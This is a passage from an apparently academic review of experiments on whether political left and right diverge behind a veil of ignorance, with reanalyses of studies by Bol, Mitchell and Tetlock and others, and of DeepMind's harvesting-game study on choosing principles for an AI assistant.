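Bol, Blais and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing an Electoral Rule*, put the argument to something close to a direct test, because they observed the same people with and without a veil. They brought 252 participants, many of them students, to laboratories in Britain and France in groups of 21. Each member of a group held a different position on a line from 0 to 20, and five candidates stood at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. The winner of an election determined what everyone earned:

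Payoff = 9 − distance from the winning candidate (but never less than 0)

Each group held four elections under plurality voting, where people vote for one candidate, and four under approval voting, where they can approve as many candidates as they like. People kept the same position for all four elections under one rule and drew a new position for the other rule. The centrist won 64% of the elections, and the candidates at the two ends won none. People at positions 0, 1, 19 and 20 earned nothing if the centrist won all four elections under a rule, but those at 0 and 1 earned something if the candidate at 5 won even once.

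Such wins were slightly more common under approval voting, so it spread earnings more widely. Over four elections, an average of 19 of the 21 people earned at least one point under approval voting, compared with 17.6 under plurality. Under both rules, people earned about 15 points on average, and somebody usually earned nothing. People behind the veil therefore had little reason to prefer either rule for its average or worst outcome.

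Participants saw a summary of these results and then chose a rule for an extra election. They chose twice, once knowing their new position and once behind the veil, and half of them made the choice behind the veil first. The experimenters applied one participant's choice, picked at random, so nobody had a reason to choose tactically. At the end, participants answered two survey questions about equality, such as whether their country would have fewer problems if it treated people more equally. Bol and colleagues combined the answers into a scale of egalitarian values from 0 to 8.

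Participants chose approval voting 60% of the time when they knew their position and 62% of the time behind the veil. The table gives the change in a participant's probability of choosing it, in percentage points.

| | Position known | Behind the veil |
|---|---|---|
| One step up the egalitarian scale | +2.2 (p = 0.06) | +4.3 (p = 0.04) |
| One more payoff point for her position under approval voting | +2.0 (p = 0.08) | +0.7 (p = 0.42) |

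Egalitarian values made a difference of about 30 percentage points behind the veil, from the least to the most egalitarian participants, compared with about 15 points when participants knew their positions. Self-interest also made a difference of about 30 points across its range when participants knew their positions.

The relevant test is the interaction, the difference between the effects of egalitarian values with and without the veil. The effect was 2.2 percentage points per step larger behind the veil, with a standard error of 1.4 and a p-value of 0.12. Bol and colleagues take this to suggest that values matter equally in both conditions, but the experiment was too small to establish that. A rough 95% interval for the change runs from −0.5 to +5 points, so the veil might leave the effect of values as it was or more than triple it. With only 12 sessions, the real uncertainty is probably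 somewhat greater. These figures do not fit well with a large fall in the effect of values, which the narrowing view would need.

Values made no difference in sessions where the two rules had produced similarly equal earnings. In sessions where approval voting had paid at least three more people than the other rule, egalitarian values predicted the choice in both conditions. In the most extreme case, each step up the scale raised the probability of choosing approval voting by 10 percentage points when positions were known and by 24 behind the veil. Egalitarians were evidently responding to how the rule had distributed the money, not to the pleasure of approving several candidates. The published paper's main conclusion, that values guide choice with and without a veil, applies to the sessions where approval voting had paid more people.

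An earlier conference abstract by Bol, Blais and colleagues, *People's Favorite Electoral Rule Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, reported that participants followed their interest when they knew their position and their values when they did not. The published figures don't support so clear a division, because when participants knew their position, the evidence for an effect of interest (p = 0.08) was no stronger than the evidence for an effect of values (p = 0.06).

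Each participant chose a voting rule twice, once knowing their position and once behind the veil, and about 30% switched. Of the 150 who picked approval voting when they knew their position, those who kept it behind the veil scored 0.91 higher on the egalitarian scale than those who moved to plurality. Among the 102 who first picked plurality, the corresponding difference was small and could be due to chance.

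Approval voting was more equal over a series of four elections because different candidates won, but each extra election stood alone, with newly drawn positions. In a single election, 17 people get points if the centrist wins and only 14 do if the candidate at 5 wins. Approval voting elects the centrist slightly less often, so an egalitarian who worked this out would have had a small reason to choose plurality. Participants seem to have carried over an impression of which rule was fairer. Most voters probably judge electoral rules this way too, but it connects values to choice more loosely than the paper's language suggests. The two survey questions also measured egalitarian values only roughly, which would tend to make the effect look smaller than it is in both conditions.

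A more serious limitation for the present question is that Bol and colleagues report no comparison of left and right. Their scale measures egalitarian values, which are more common on the left but are not the same as political orientation. They cite research on citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people meet to consider electoral reform. Patrick Fournier and others found in 2011 that assembly members chose according to their general values and were not influenced by their party preferences, although Bol and colleagues also cite a later study with contrary evidence. Values could therefore still affect choices behind a veil while party differences fade.

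### Other experiments that vary what people know

Two experiments from the previous section measured political orientation. In Bjerk's, as in Bol's, choices differed more by political orientation behind the veil than without it, but too few of Bjerk's students were conservative for this to be strong evidence. In the experiment by Durante and colleagues, political orientation was most clearly related to students' choices when they chose as impartial spectators.

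Averaged over all the situations they studied, Durante and colleagues attribute about 81% of the weight in students' decisions to their own income, 15% to their dislike of risk and only 3% to the income of the lowest earner. When they considered only incomes that did not depend on merit, the weight on own income fell to 73% and the weight on the lowest earner rose to 10%. If convictions about fairness normally have so little influence, hiding people's income could make that influence much easier to see. However, every student went through the roles in the same order, so some may have kept to their earlier answers to appear consistent, and others may have felt free to be selfish after showing some generosity. Bol's alternating order avoids this problem.

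Farina and Grimalda (2011), in *A cross-country experimental comparison of preferences for redistribution*, used a design that could measure how the political gap changes when the decisions are about money instead of voting rules. Participants in the United States, Italy and Norway each made four decisions about redistributing their group's earnings. They made the first under a condition of impersonality, the next two behind a veil and the last knowing their position. Comparing left and right at each decision would show whether the gap grows or shrinks as people learn more about their place. Farina and Grimalda wanted to separate the demand for redistribution due to luck from the demand due to merit. A later paper from the same project, Grimalda, Farina and colleagues (2022), *Why do Preferences for Redistribution Differ Across Countries?*, concentrates on differences between countries.

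A veil may also affect people who have nothing to gain. In Bernasconi, Longo and Maggian (2023), *When merit breeds luck (or not)*, two members of each group of three earned 100 or 50 points according to how well they answered questions, and luck then moved 20 or 40 points from one to the other. The third member, an observer, received a fixed 75 points. All three chose a tax rate. The two earners knew who had done better in some sessions but not in others.

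Selfish choices were less common behind the veil, as expected. More surprisingly, observers' choices also changed, even though their own pay was the same in both conditions. Bernasconi and colleagues found that when the earners did not know their places, observers asked for more redistribution as inequality rose, and also when luck had put the worse performer ahead. When the earners did know, there were only slight signs of the first response and none of the second. The veil must therefore have done something besides hiding the chooser's own interest, perhaps by making observers think less about disappointing a particular person. This supports the idea that fairness has more influence behind a veil, but the experiment did not compare people on the left with people on the right.

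### Whether left and right have different ideas of fairness

The political gap can survive the veil only if people have convictions about fairness and those convictions differ between left and right. The following studies test these premises without a veil by asking people to divide money between others, usually with nothing at stake for themselves.

Laméris, Jong-A-Pin and Wiese (2018), in *An Experimental Test of the Validity of Survey-Measured Political Ideology*, asked whether a person's place on a left-right scale predicts how they trade equality against efficiency. Students at the University of Groningen placed themselves on the scale an average of about two and a half weeks before the experiment, so they were unlikely to connect the two. The analysis covers 101 students who each divided money between themselves and two others. In the main round, someone who had done well could either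 give all three people 10, or keep 10 and give the others 18 and 6. The first option is best for the worst-off and the second has the larger total, so the choice resembles the one between the prioritarian and maximising principles.

When the students had earned the money in a coding task, those on the right were 29 percentage points more likely than those in the centre to choose the larger total. When the amount depended on luck, they were 24 points less likely than those in the centre to do so, though this difference could be due to chance. The contrast between earned and unearned money is statistically significant. Laméris and colleagues conclude that placing oneself on the right predicts behaviour when people feel entitled to the money, and that placing oneself on the left does not predict behaviour at all.

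Their comparison group is the centre, however. With earned money, left-wing students were also 26 points more likely than centrists to choose the larger total, so left and right were only 3 or 4 points apart. In another round, where choosing equality cost the decision-maker one unit, left and right were about 21 points apart. None of these figures is precise, because each of the six groups had only about 17 students. But the main round is a reason for caution, because the expected gap between left and right hardly appeared even though the experimenters had removed self-interest.

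Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, used far larger samples and measured people's ideas of fairness directly. In their American survey, which had 1,975 responses, each respondent made two decisions about a pair of workers, one with $4 and the other with nothing. In one decision, a lottery had determined who got the money, and in the other, the more productive worker had received it. Respondents could move any amount from one worker to the other.

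| Type | Inequality from luck | Inequality from merit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Equalises | Equalises | 11.9% |
| Meritocrat | Equalises | Accepts at least some | 49.7% |
| Libertarian | Accepts | Accepts | 5.3% |
| Other | – | – | 33.1% |

These decisions predicted opinions about real policies, including universal health care and unemployment benefits. Egalitarians supported redistribution 0.88 standard deviations more than libertarians did, nearly twice the difference between the highest and lowest income brackets. The difference fell to 0.53 after Harrs and Sterba adjusted for background and for beliefs about the causes of success, and to 0.35 after they also adjusted for political ideology. Fairness types therefore overlap with the left-right scale, but ideology does not account for most of the 0.53 difference. A survey of 10,366 people in five European countries gave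 similar results.

Egalitarians also wanted much more redistribution than libertarians within each political camp, among left-wing and right-wing voters and among supporters of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Harrs and Sterba found no sign that the two sides give fairness different weight, although some psychologists, notably Jonathan Haidt, have argued that fairness matters mainly to the left and that the right relies more on values such as group loyalty. If that argument were correct, right-wingers behind a veil would have few convictions about fairness to apply.

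This finding supports the view that values survive the veil, but it also exposes a weakness in that view. If egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians were equally common in both parties, the parties would choose alike even if everyone behind the veil followed her own convictions. The evidence on whether the types are equally common is mixed. According to Harrs and Sterba, studies by Cappelen and others in 2013 and by Almås and others in 2020 found different shares in different political camps, while Andre found no difference between Republicans and Democrats in 2024. Bol's experiment therefore provides evidence that values guide choice behind a veil, but not yet that there is a political gap there.

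### Convictions that may come from a person's circumstances

Even if people keep their political convictions behind the veil, a critic may suspect that their jobs and incomes outside the laboratory shaped those convictions.

Demel, Barr and colleagues offer some evidence for this suspicion in *Commitment to political ideology is a luxury only students can afford*. They recruited employed people, unemployed people and students in the Spanish cities of Bilbao and Córdoba. The members of each group of four started with €6, €10, €12 and €16, assigned either by performance in a simple manual task or by chance. Each participant saw which amount was hers, so there was no veil, and then redistributed the group's €44 however she liked. Forty-one people kept everything, and neither politics nor employment status predicted who did.

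Demel and colleagues measured how much the remaining participants respected earnings. For each extra euro a recipient started with, employed people gave her about 40 cents more if she had earned it than if she had got it by luck, whatever their politics. Unemployed people drew no clear distinction between earned money and luck. Politics made a statistically significant difference only among students. On a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right), the estimates imply that a student at 2 gave about 12 cents more per euro if it was earned rather than due to luck, and a student at 8 gave about 59 cents more.

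The proposed explanation is that people avoid principles that would make them uncomfortable about their own lives. An employed person would feel uneasy believing in equality while keeping her wages, and an unemployed person would feel uneasy believing in merit while receiving support. Students have little to share and expect to contribute later, so they can believe in either principle without discomfort. If this is right, experiments on students exaggerate the influence of ideology. In an older population, an apparent effect of political values behind the veil could also reflect self-interest that the veil did not remove.

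The title claims more than the data can support. The effect of politics was 0.078 among students, −0.003 among the employed and 0.051 among the unemployed. The difference between students and employed people has a standard error of about 0.06, so it could easily be due to chance, and the estimate for the unemployed is closer to the students' estimate. The contrast between employed and unemployed people is much better supported, and it suggests that circumstances affect what people regard as fair.

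A large American experiment suggests that circumstances play a more limited role. Brunetti, Grimalda and Marino (2025), in *Trickle-Down Economics, Merit, and Redistribution*, recruited 1,200 people from the poorest fifth of the population and 1,146 from the richest fifth. With nothing at stake themselves, participants decided how much of $50 to move from a high-earning entrepreneur to someone earning less than $10,000 a year. The poor moved only marginally more than the rich. Both groups responded most to the hours the poorer person worked, and next to the hours the entrepreneur worked.

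If people's idea of fairness depended only on their income, two such different groups should have disagreed much more. Brunetti and colleagues report that economic and political identity still influenced the decisions. People who think that political values survive the veil would predict both the small difference by income and the continuing influence of politics. But the spectators knew that they would never hold either position. Someone behind a veil may end up as the poor recipient, and fear of that outcome could lead people on the left and right to make more similar choices, an effect that spectators' judgements do not reveal.

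## The view that left and right divide over facts more than principles

Mitchell and Tetlock (2009), in *Disentangling Reasons and Rationalizations*, suggest that beliefs about how society works may cause political disagreements about justice just as often as differences in values do. For example, a person who fears ending up poor will probably consider it fair to share if she thinks most poor people in her society were unlucky, but she may not if she thinks most of them could have worked harder. A veil that hides only her position does not change this belief. If so, an experimenter could bring left and right closer together by stating the facts, with or without a veil.

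### The same principle with different beliefs

Lena, on the left, and Rob, on the right, might hold the same principle, that society should share out income from luck and let people keep income from effort. Lena believes that effort accounts for 30% of income, so she wants to share 70%. Rob believes that it accounts for 60%, so he wants to share 40%. An opinion poll would show a gap of 30 percentage points between them, which readers might attribute to a disagreement about equality.

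Behind a position-only veil, Lena and Rob don't know what they earn, but each still believes what they did before about effort, so the gap between what they ask for is still 30 points. If they are told that effort accounts for 45% of income in the society they are judging, both will ask for 55% and the gap will disappear. If Lena also values equality for its own sake and always asks for an extra 10 points because of it, the gap is 40 points before they learn the facts and 10 points afterwards, and the remaining 10 points come from values.

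An ordinary survey cannot separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about principles. Mitchell and Tetlock warn that apparent agreement about justice can also mislead, because people may merely share a false belief, for instance about how easily the poor become rich.

American partisans hold different beliefs about merit. According to Courthouse News, a Pew Research Center survey of January 2020 found that 82% of Democrats but 45% of Republicans thought people are rich mainly because they have had advantages. Asked about poverty, 86% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans blamed obstacles rather than a lack of hard work. According to an opinion column, QOSHE's *Don't blame racism for inequality in America* (2025), 88% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats believe that people who work can succeed, with the Democratic figure down from 68% ten years earlier.

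Some of this difference may come from people understanding the same words differently. Skeptic Research Center (2025) found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think that poor people, women and some ethnic groups have fewer opportunities in education and work, but cautioned that the two parties may interpret the questions differently. For example, "opportunity" could mean a legal right to apply for a job or a realistic chance of getting it.

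### Inventing a society to control the facts

Gregory Mitchell, a legal scholar, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, worked with colleagues on a method they call the hypothetical-society paradigm. The researchers describe an imaginary society and set the facts about it, such as the average income, the spread of incomes, the poverty line and how far effort determines earnings. Participants then judge which arrangements would be fair there.

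In *Judgments of Social Justice* (Mitchell and colleagues, 1993), participants read about three societies, in which the correlation between effort and income was 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. A correlation of 1 would mean that income rises exactly in line with effort, and 0 that the two are unrelated. If effort and income both follow a bell curve, 86% of people who work harder than average earn more than average in the first society, compared with 67% in the second and 53% in the third, where hard work improves a person's chances only slightly.

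Participants compared income distributions two at a time and chose the fairer one. The researchers used these choices to rank the distributions and compared that ranking with the rankings that different theories of justice imply. The invented distributions below illustrate four such theories, with the poverty line at $15,000.

| Poorest person's income | Average income | Theory that ranks it first |
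|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,000 | Egalitarian: make incomes equal |
| $24,000 | $30,000 | Maximin: raise the lowest income |
| $18,000 | $36,000 | Compromise: keep everyone out of poverty, then raise the average |
| $8,000 | $42,000 | Utilitarian: raise the average |

Maximin corresponds to the prioritarian principle, the compromise to the floor principle and the utilitarian ranking to the maximising principle.

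Rawls's veil inspired the method, but Mitchell and Tetlock explain that they could not make participants forget who they were, as a true veil requires. To remove self-interest, they instead asked participants to judge each society as impartial spectators who would never live in it.

### Agreement at the extremes and disagreement in the middle

Where effort was well rewarded, both liberals and conservatives accepted considerable inequality but disliked distributions that let people fall below the poverty line. Where effort counted for little, a majority of each side favoured maximin. Mitchell and Tetlock add that many committed conservatives embraced equality when only chance had decided people's status, and many committed liberals embraced efficiency when only hard work had.

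These shifts count against the common suspicion that people in political arguments talk about merit only to justify a hierarchy they already like. A conservative who only wanted to defend inequality would have had no reason to stop defending it after learning that luck had caused it.

In the middle society, liberals leaned towards equality and conservatives towards efficiency, and the two sides disagreed more than in either of the other societies. Most people on each side still favoured maximin. The researchers' explanation for the gap is that liberals could focus on chance, and conservatives on effort and ability. By the bell-curve calculation, a third of the people who work harder than average in this society earn less than average and two-thirds earn more, so each side can point to plenty of real cases.

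The experiment produced the most disagreement in this middle society, which participants consistently thought most resembled the United States. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 10,357 American adults in November 2025 whether the country's economic system is fair, 48% called it at least somewhat fair and 50% called it not too fair or not at all fair.

The middle society is also a problem for the view that left and right divide over facts. All the participants had read the same figure, so they could not have disagreed about the correlation. They may have filled in other facts for themselves, such as whether the hard workers who stayed poor had made bad decisions. Or they may have disagreed about which mistake is worse, leaving a hard worker in poverty or supporting someone who made no effort. Mitchell and Tetlock similarly suggest that ambiguity lets people err in the direction their values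 favour. A disagreement about which mistake to risk is about values, and it has little effect when nearly everyone's income is deserved or nearly everyone's is due to luck.

The results may also explain why Frohlich's groups, who chose behind a veil, mostly preferred an income floor to maximin. Mitchell and Tetlock suspect that those groups assumed effort would be rewarded. If so, some differences in results between veil experiments come from facts that the experimenters did not specify.

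### Redistribution, waste and work requirements

Ten years later, Mitchell, Tetlock and colleagues (2003), in *Experiments Behind the Veil*, tested whether people's judgments of fairness depend on somebody already having the money. Participants judged some income distributions as starting points for a society, and equivalent ones as the result of taking income from one group and giving it to another. In the societies where merit counted moderately or strongly, they considered redistribution significantly less fair than the equivalent starting distribution. Both liberals and conservatives also paid more attention to merit when they judged redistribution.

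This distinction affects how far results carry over from one experiment to another. In the fruit harvest, sending the helper to Ana takes no baskets from Dan, whereas the taxes in Bjerk's experiment took tokens from high earners. People could, without contradiction, favour the prioritarian principle for new help and oppose it for harvests that already belong to someone.

Everyone tolerated more inequality as merit increased, which supports the idea that beliefs about merit matter on both sides. But liberals emphasized equality more than conservatives did in every condition. Since both sides had the same information, this is good evidence that a difference in values remains when the facts are fixed. In the example of Lena and Rob, that difference corresponds to the 10 points that remain after the facts are stated.

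The second 2003 experiment varied who received a transfer and how much of it was lost, as when the government takes $100 from a rich person but delivers only $70 to a poor one. Economists compare such a transfer to a leaky bucket. According to Mitchell and Tetlock, conservatives were more sensitive than liberals to this waste when the recipients were deserving. Perhaps conservatives were reluctant to help undeserving recipients even without any waste, so waste could change their judgement only when they were otherwise willing to help. Conservatives also cared more about requiring recipients to work, while liberals did not distinguish between benefits with and without that requirement.

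### Beliefs about why people need help

Beliefs and values are also the two competing explanations in research on public assistance. In *Providing Public Assistance*, Skitka and Tetlock (1993) asked 166 students in Illinois and California to play the director of a health agency and divide $100 million among eight programmes. One programme supplied uninsured people with AZT, a drug that prolonged the lives of AIDS patients. The researchers always told the students that this programme had too little money, and let them vote to enlarge the budget so that every patient could have the drug.

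Conservative students were less likely to vote for the increase and more inclined to think the patients wanted a free ride or did not try hard enough. After the researchers adjusted for this belief, the political difference was no longer statistically significant. Self-interest did not explain the difference. Half of the students stood to lose $2 of their $3 pay if the vote passed, but this had no significant effect on how they voted.

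Adjusting for egalitarian values alone also made the political difference insignificant. The belief about responsibility explained more when the researchers entered all the variables together, but it could still be partly an excuse for not wanting to pay for the drug. The researchers measured conservatism here with a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which is not a good measure of economic views. A better test is to state why each person needs help.

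In another experiment by Skitka and Tetlock, 42 students chose which unemployed people should receive job training when there was enough for everyone. The table gives the average number of people chosen out of every four.

| Reason for unemployment | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Laziness | 1.89 | 0.87 |
| Laziness, since reformed | 2.83 | 1.91 |
| Alcohol problem | 1.39 | 0.61 |
| Alcohol problem, since reformed | 3.33 | 3.70 |
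| Not the person's own fault | 3.87 | 3.72 |

Both sides helped nearly everyone who was not at fault, but liberals helped people who were at fault and had not changed their behavior about twice as often as conservatives did. The two sides therefore shared a principle about bad luck but disagreed about how much help people should lose for bad choices. Skitka and Tetlock found that conservatives' refusals were related to anger and disgust at the applicants, which correcting the facts would not necessarily remove.

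The sample was small, and the "conservatives" were just the more conservative half of it. The method is also limited because participants may not accept the facts an experimenter gives them. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to believe that the reformed applicants had really changed.

In their earlier research, from 1992, Skitka and Tetlock varied how much help was available. When there was too little for everyone, liberals and conservatives both denied help to people they held responsible for their own situation. When there was enough, only conservatives did so. Many allocation games offer a fixed amount of help, such as the ten hours in the fruit harvest, and this scarcity may make left and right look more alike.

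### Whether beliefs come before political positions

Factual beliefs affect some people's policy views more than others'. In his job-market paper, Harrs measured people's ideas of fairness and their beliefs about the causes of inequality. These beliefs strongly affected meritocrats' support for welfare policies but had a much weaker effect on other people's. This makes sense, since the cause of inequality makes no difference to egalitarians or libertarians. About half of the Americans whom Harrs and Sterba surveyed were meritocrats, so agreement about the facts could settle a good part of the dispute but not all of it. Harrs also followed individuals through the coronavirus pandemic and found that their support for welfare changed more because their beliefs changed than because their ideas of fairness did.

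Politics can also influence beliefs. According to *Explanations for Inequality and Partisan Polarization in the U.S.*, politicians rely on factual claims to defend their proposals, so when the parties' proposals move apart, their accounts of the facts will too. Someone who adopted her belief about merit along with her party's tax policy may still support the policy after giving up the belief.

People also adjust their beliefs to suit their own interests. Ahumada (2024) found that people attributed others' success to luck as an excuse, and that doing so made them less willing to share their earnings with their partners. They also tended to adopt whichever idea of fairness justified an allocation that benefited them. A veil may therefore reduce factual disagreement more than Lena and Rob's example suggests, because people have less reason to adjust their beliefs when they do not know which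 ones would benefit them. This applies mainly to facts about the experiment, since participants usually formed their beliefs about their own country long before it.

Telling people how unequal incomes really are has had limited effects outside such experiments, according to the studies reviewed in *What do people value in equality?* (Grimalda, Brunetti and colleagues, 2025). This is a weaker objection to the view that left and right divide over facts than it seems, because the studies told people about the size of inequality rather than its cause. Lena and Rob could both learn that the rich earn twice as much as they thought without changing their minds about the role of effort.

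The economist Stefanie Stantcheva found that Americans' support for tax policies was most closely related to their views on fairness and the benefits of redistribution, and less closely to their concerns about efficiency, The Fiscal Times reported. This is harder to reconcile with a purely factual dispute, because efficiency should have mattered more if people mainly disagreed about whether taxes damage the economy. But people may consider a tax unfair because they believe the rich worked for their money, so her result does not completely separate facts from values.

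### Spectators compared with people behind a veil

Spectators and people behind a veil both lack a reason to favour a particular position, but only people behind a veil have to live with the result. Their choice therefore resembles choosing where to live, which can produce a different answer from judging what is fair. In 1993, Lisa Ordóñez and Barbara Mellers found that most of their participants rated societies that rewarded effort as fair, but preferred to live in societies with a high minimum income.

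Aguiar, Becker and Miller (*Whose impartiality?*, 2010) compared the two roles directly. They gave three people unequal starting amounts, averaging 40 tokens, and asked participants to divide another 180 tokens among them. Some participants were among the three but did not know which amount was theirs. Others were detached observers with a fixed payment. A further group of spectators also received a fixed payment for the decision, but had a low, medium or high starting amount of their own. The study took place at a German university, with 192 participants and 12 rounds.

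| Role | Decisions that made final amounts equal |
|---|---|
| Behind the veil | 57% |
| Detached observer | 68% |
| Spectator with a starting amount | 54% |

Mitchell's participants most resembled the detached observers, who were the most egalitarian. Spectators with a starting amount favoured whoever had the same amount, although they gained nothing by it. Behind the veil, people who were more willing to take risks divided the tokens less equally. Aguiar and colleagues found no significant effect of risk attitude among spectators or observers, but these groups were much smaller and the estimated effects were almost as large as behind the veil, so the contrast is less certain than it looks.

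Aguiar and colleagues describe two earlier comparisons in which outsiders were instead more tolerant of inequality. Amiel and others found that detached observers were more willing than people who imagined being affected to accept policies that moved income from the poor to the rich. Traub and others found that outside umpires were much less averse to inequality than people with a stake. Researchers cannot simply adjust spectators' answers up or down to predict what people would choose behind a veil.

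Spectators also bring their own experience to their judgements. In later studies of hypothetical societies by Scott, Michelbach and others, merit affected only women's judgements in one sample. In another, it affected how white participants traded equality against efficiency, but not how members of racial minorities did. Mitchell and Tetlock think this suggests that people may struggle to set aside their own history with merit in America. Political experience could similarly affect both spectators and people behind a veil that hides only their position.

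The 1993 and 2003 experiments suggest that left and right differ less when researchers fix the relevant facts, particularly when either luck or effort clearly dominates. The experiments are still evidence about values, but they are of limited use for predicting choices behind a veil of ignorance. They don't show whether the remaining difference would be larger or smaller among people who might end up poor. Aguiar and colleagues compared roles, not political groups, so their study doesn't answer this either.

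### What the view predicts for games with stated rules

If left and right divide mainly over facts, they should agree most in games whose rules are fully stated, such as DeepMind's harvesting game. The rules would have to cover the facts people normally argue about, especially why some players are worse off and how much good it would do to help them. Agreement should be greatest when those players are worse off clearly because of luck or clearly because of effort. A game that mixes the two could still divide people, as Mitchell's middle society did.

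The political gap in such a game should also be small when players know their positions, so a small gap behind the veil could be due to the clear rules rather than the veil. Separating the two explanations would require varying both the veil and the information, so that both with and without the veil, some participants know why the worst-off are worse off and others have to guess. The 1993 experiment varied the stated role of effort but did not compare a stated role with an unstated one.

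Not all existing results fit the prediction. In the second experiment by Esarey and colleagues, ideology was related to people's willingness to reduce inequality caused by luck, where the hypothetical societies would lead us to expect agreement. Even if the prediction is right, agreement in a game may not extend to politics. Lena and Rob both ask for 55% when they are told how much effort matters, but if the next question is about their own country, she will again say 70% and he will say 40%.

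## The DeepMind harvesting-game studies and what they show about politics

In DeepMind's harvesting game, a random draw determines which players are badly off, and the participant chooses whether an AI assistant should help those players or raise the group's total. Weidinger and colleagues ran five studies of the game and asked participants about their politics, both with and without the veil. In their article, however, they report how politics relates to choice only for participants behind the veil, so any agreement they found across political orientations could come from the game's clear rules instead of the veil.

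The studies grew out of a proposal by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who also co-wrote the article. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asked which principles people would choose for AI if they knew neither their position in society nor their own moral beliefs. He expected their concerns to move them towards egalitarian or prioritarian principles. The veil in the game hid only a player's position, meaning their field, so players still knew their own moral beliefs.

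### Four fields and one assistant

Each participant played in a group of four, with each player harvesting trees in a separate field. Some fields had many more trees than others, so how much a player could gather depended largely on the field they drew. Participants expected a bonus for every tree they harvested, including any the assistant collected for them. The researchers told each participant that they had been randomly selected to choose the assistant's principle, and that the other players would never find out who had chosen it.

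The prioritarian option was to collect trees "for the players who are most disadvantaged", and the maximising option was to collect "as many trees as possible". Because trees were easier to gather in dense fields, an assistant following the maximising principle helped players who were already doing well. In the real-time version of the game, the assistant worked mainly in the two sparser fields under the prioritarian principle and in the two denser ones under the maximising principle, so each principle favoured half of the positions.

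Before choosing a principle, participants in the known-position condition learned which field they had. The others learned it just after choosing. Everyone then saw the group's harvests, explained their choice in their own words, and said which principle they would pick for another round in a newly drawn field. They answered the questions about risk and politics last.

The game made agreement fairly easy. The assistant added help without taking from anyone's harvest, and Mitchell and Tetlock's experiments suggest that people object to this less than to redistribution. The stakes were also low, with a maximum harvesting bonus of £1.50. The other three players were bots, which the researchers told participants before they chose in study 4 but not in the other studies. The researchers paid everyone the full bonus in the end, to be fair to people who had given up money for players who did not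 exist.

### How much the veil changed people's choices

Weidinger and colleagues recruited 2,508 people and analysed data from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. The odds ratios below compare the odds of choosing the prioritarian principle behind the veil with the odds when participants knew their positions.

| Study | Version of the game | People analysed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
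| 1 | Described in words and charts | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Same as study 1, with a larger sample | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Played in real time with an avatar | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 196 | Not significant (p = 0.21) |

If half of a group would choose the prioritarian principle with positions known, an odds ratio of 2.6 would raise that share to 72%, and one of 9.3 would raise it to 90%. The two large studies estimate the odds ratio much more precisely than the first, at between 2 and 3. The statistical model allows for the effect of each person's field in the known-position condition, so these odds ratios are not simply the ratio of the two groups' overall odds.

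Study 5 kept the bar charts but removed the verbal descriptions, and the veil had no significant effect. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need words to start thinking about the moral side of the choice. That may be right, but with only 196 people the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. In study 4, which had 213 people, an odds ratio as large as 4.5 was only just significant (p = 0.049). To show that the words matter, the researchers would have to test whether the veil's effect differs between study 5 and the other studies. They report no such test in the article.

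Gabriel and McKee (2023) wrote in the company's announcement, *How can we build human values into AI?*, that participants behind the veil consistently preferred to help the disadvantaged, and that this pattern emerged "across all five different variations of the game". This could be literally true if it means only that most people behind the veil chose the prioritarian principle in every study. But a reader would probably take it to mean that the veil changed people's choices in all five studies, whereas the article describes study 5 as a case where it did not.

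Study 4 is also puzzling, because people were still more likely to choose the prioritarian principle behind the veil even though helping a badly placed bot does nobody any good. Some may have been insuring themselves against being placed in a sparse field, and others may have applied a habit of fairness without thinking about who would benefit. If insurance explains much of the choice, political orientation should predict little behind the veil, because people on the left and right can dislike a poor harvest equally.

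### What 2.5% of the variation means

In the main text, Weidinger and colleagues give political figures only for study 1, which are 2.5% for the liberal–conservative scale and 1.0% for the left–right scale. They write that these patterns extended to the other four studies and put those figures in an appendix. Gabriel and McKee state the result more strongly, saying that people behind the veil tended to choose the prioritarian principle regardless of their political orientation.

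An R² of 2.5% can correspond to a noticeable political gap. Suppose that 75% of the people behind the veil chose the prioritarian principle, which is close to the share in the blog's chart, and that half were liberals and half conservatives. About 81% of liberals and 69% of conservatives would then have chosen it, a gap of 11 percentage points. The left–right R² of 1.0% would mean a gap of about 7 points.

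Whether such a gap could be due to chance depends on the sample size, which R² does not take into account. Nagelkerke's version of R² is

R² = (1 − e^(−G/n)) / (1 − e^(2L/n))

where *n* is the number of people and *L* is the log-likelihood of a model that ignores politics and gives everyone the same probability of choosing the prioritarian principle. *G*, the likelihood-ratio statistic, is twice the amount by which the log-likelihood rises when the model includes orientation. With a 75% share, *L*/*n* is 0.75 × ln 0.75 + 0.25 × ln 0.25, or −0.562, and the bottom of the fraction is 0.675. An R² of 0.025 therefore requires *G*/*n* to be about 0.017.

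The article does not give the number of people behind the veil in each study. The table assumes that they were about half of the people analysed, or roughly 105 in study 1 and 390 in study 2, and that R² was 2.5% in both.

| | 105 people | 390 people |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio statistic | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| p-value | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives | 11 points | 11 points |
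| 95% interval for the gap | −5 to 28 points | 3 to 20 points |

The same R² is therefore compatible with no political gap in a group of 105, but is fairly strong evidence of one in a group of 390. Study 1 alone can't show that politics made little difference, because a gap of 25 points would also fit its data.

The figures support the claim that orientation is a weak predictor behind the veil. If the 75% share is about right, they also suggest agreement, because 81% and 69% are both clear majorities. They don't show whether the veil narrowed the gap, which depends on how large the gap was among people who knew their positions. If it was 20 points, the veil nearly halved it. If it was 11, the veil didn't change it, and if it was 3, the veil made it much wider.

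The last of these possibilities is quite realistic. A lottery assigned the fields, and Gabriel and McKee report that people who knew their position tended to choose whichever principle benefited them. If self-interest has a weight of 0.7, as in the earlier model, an 11-point difference in convictions would shrink to about 3 points when people know their positions. The article's main text reports no test of whether the effect of orientation differed between the two conditions.

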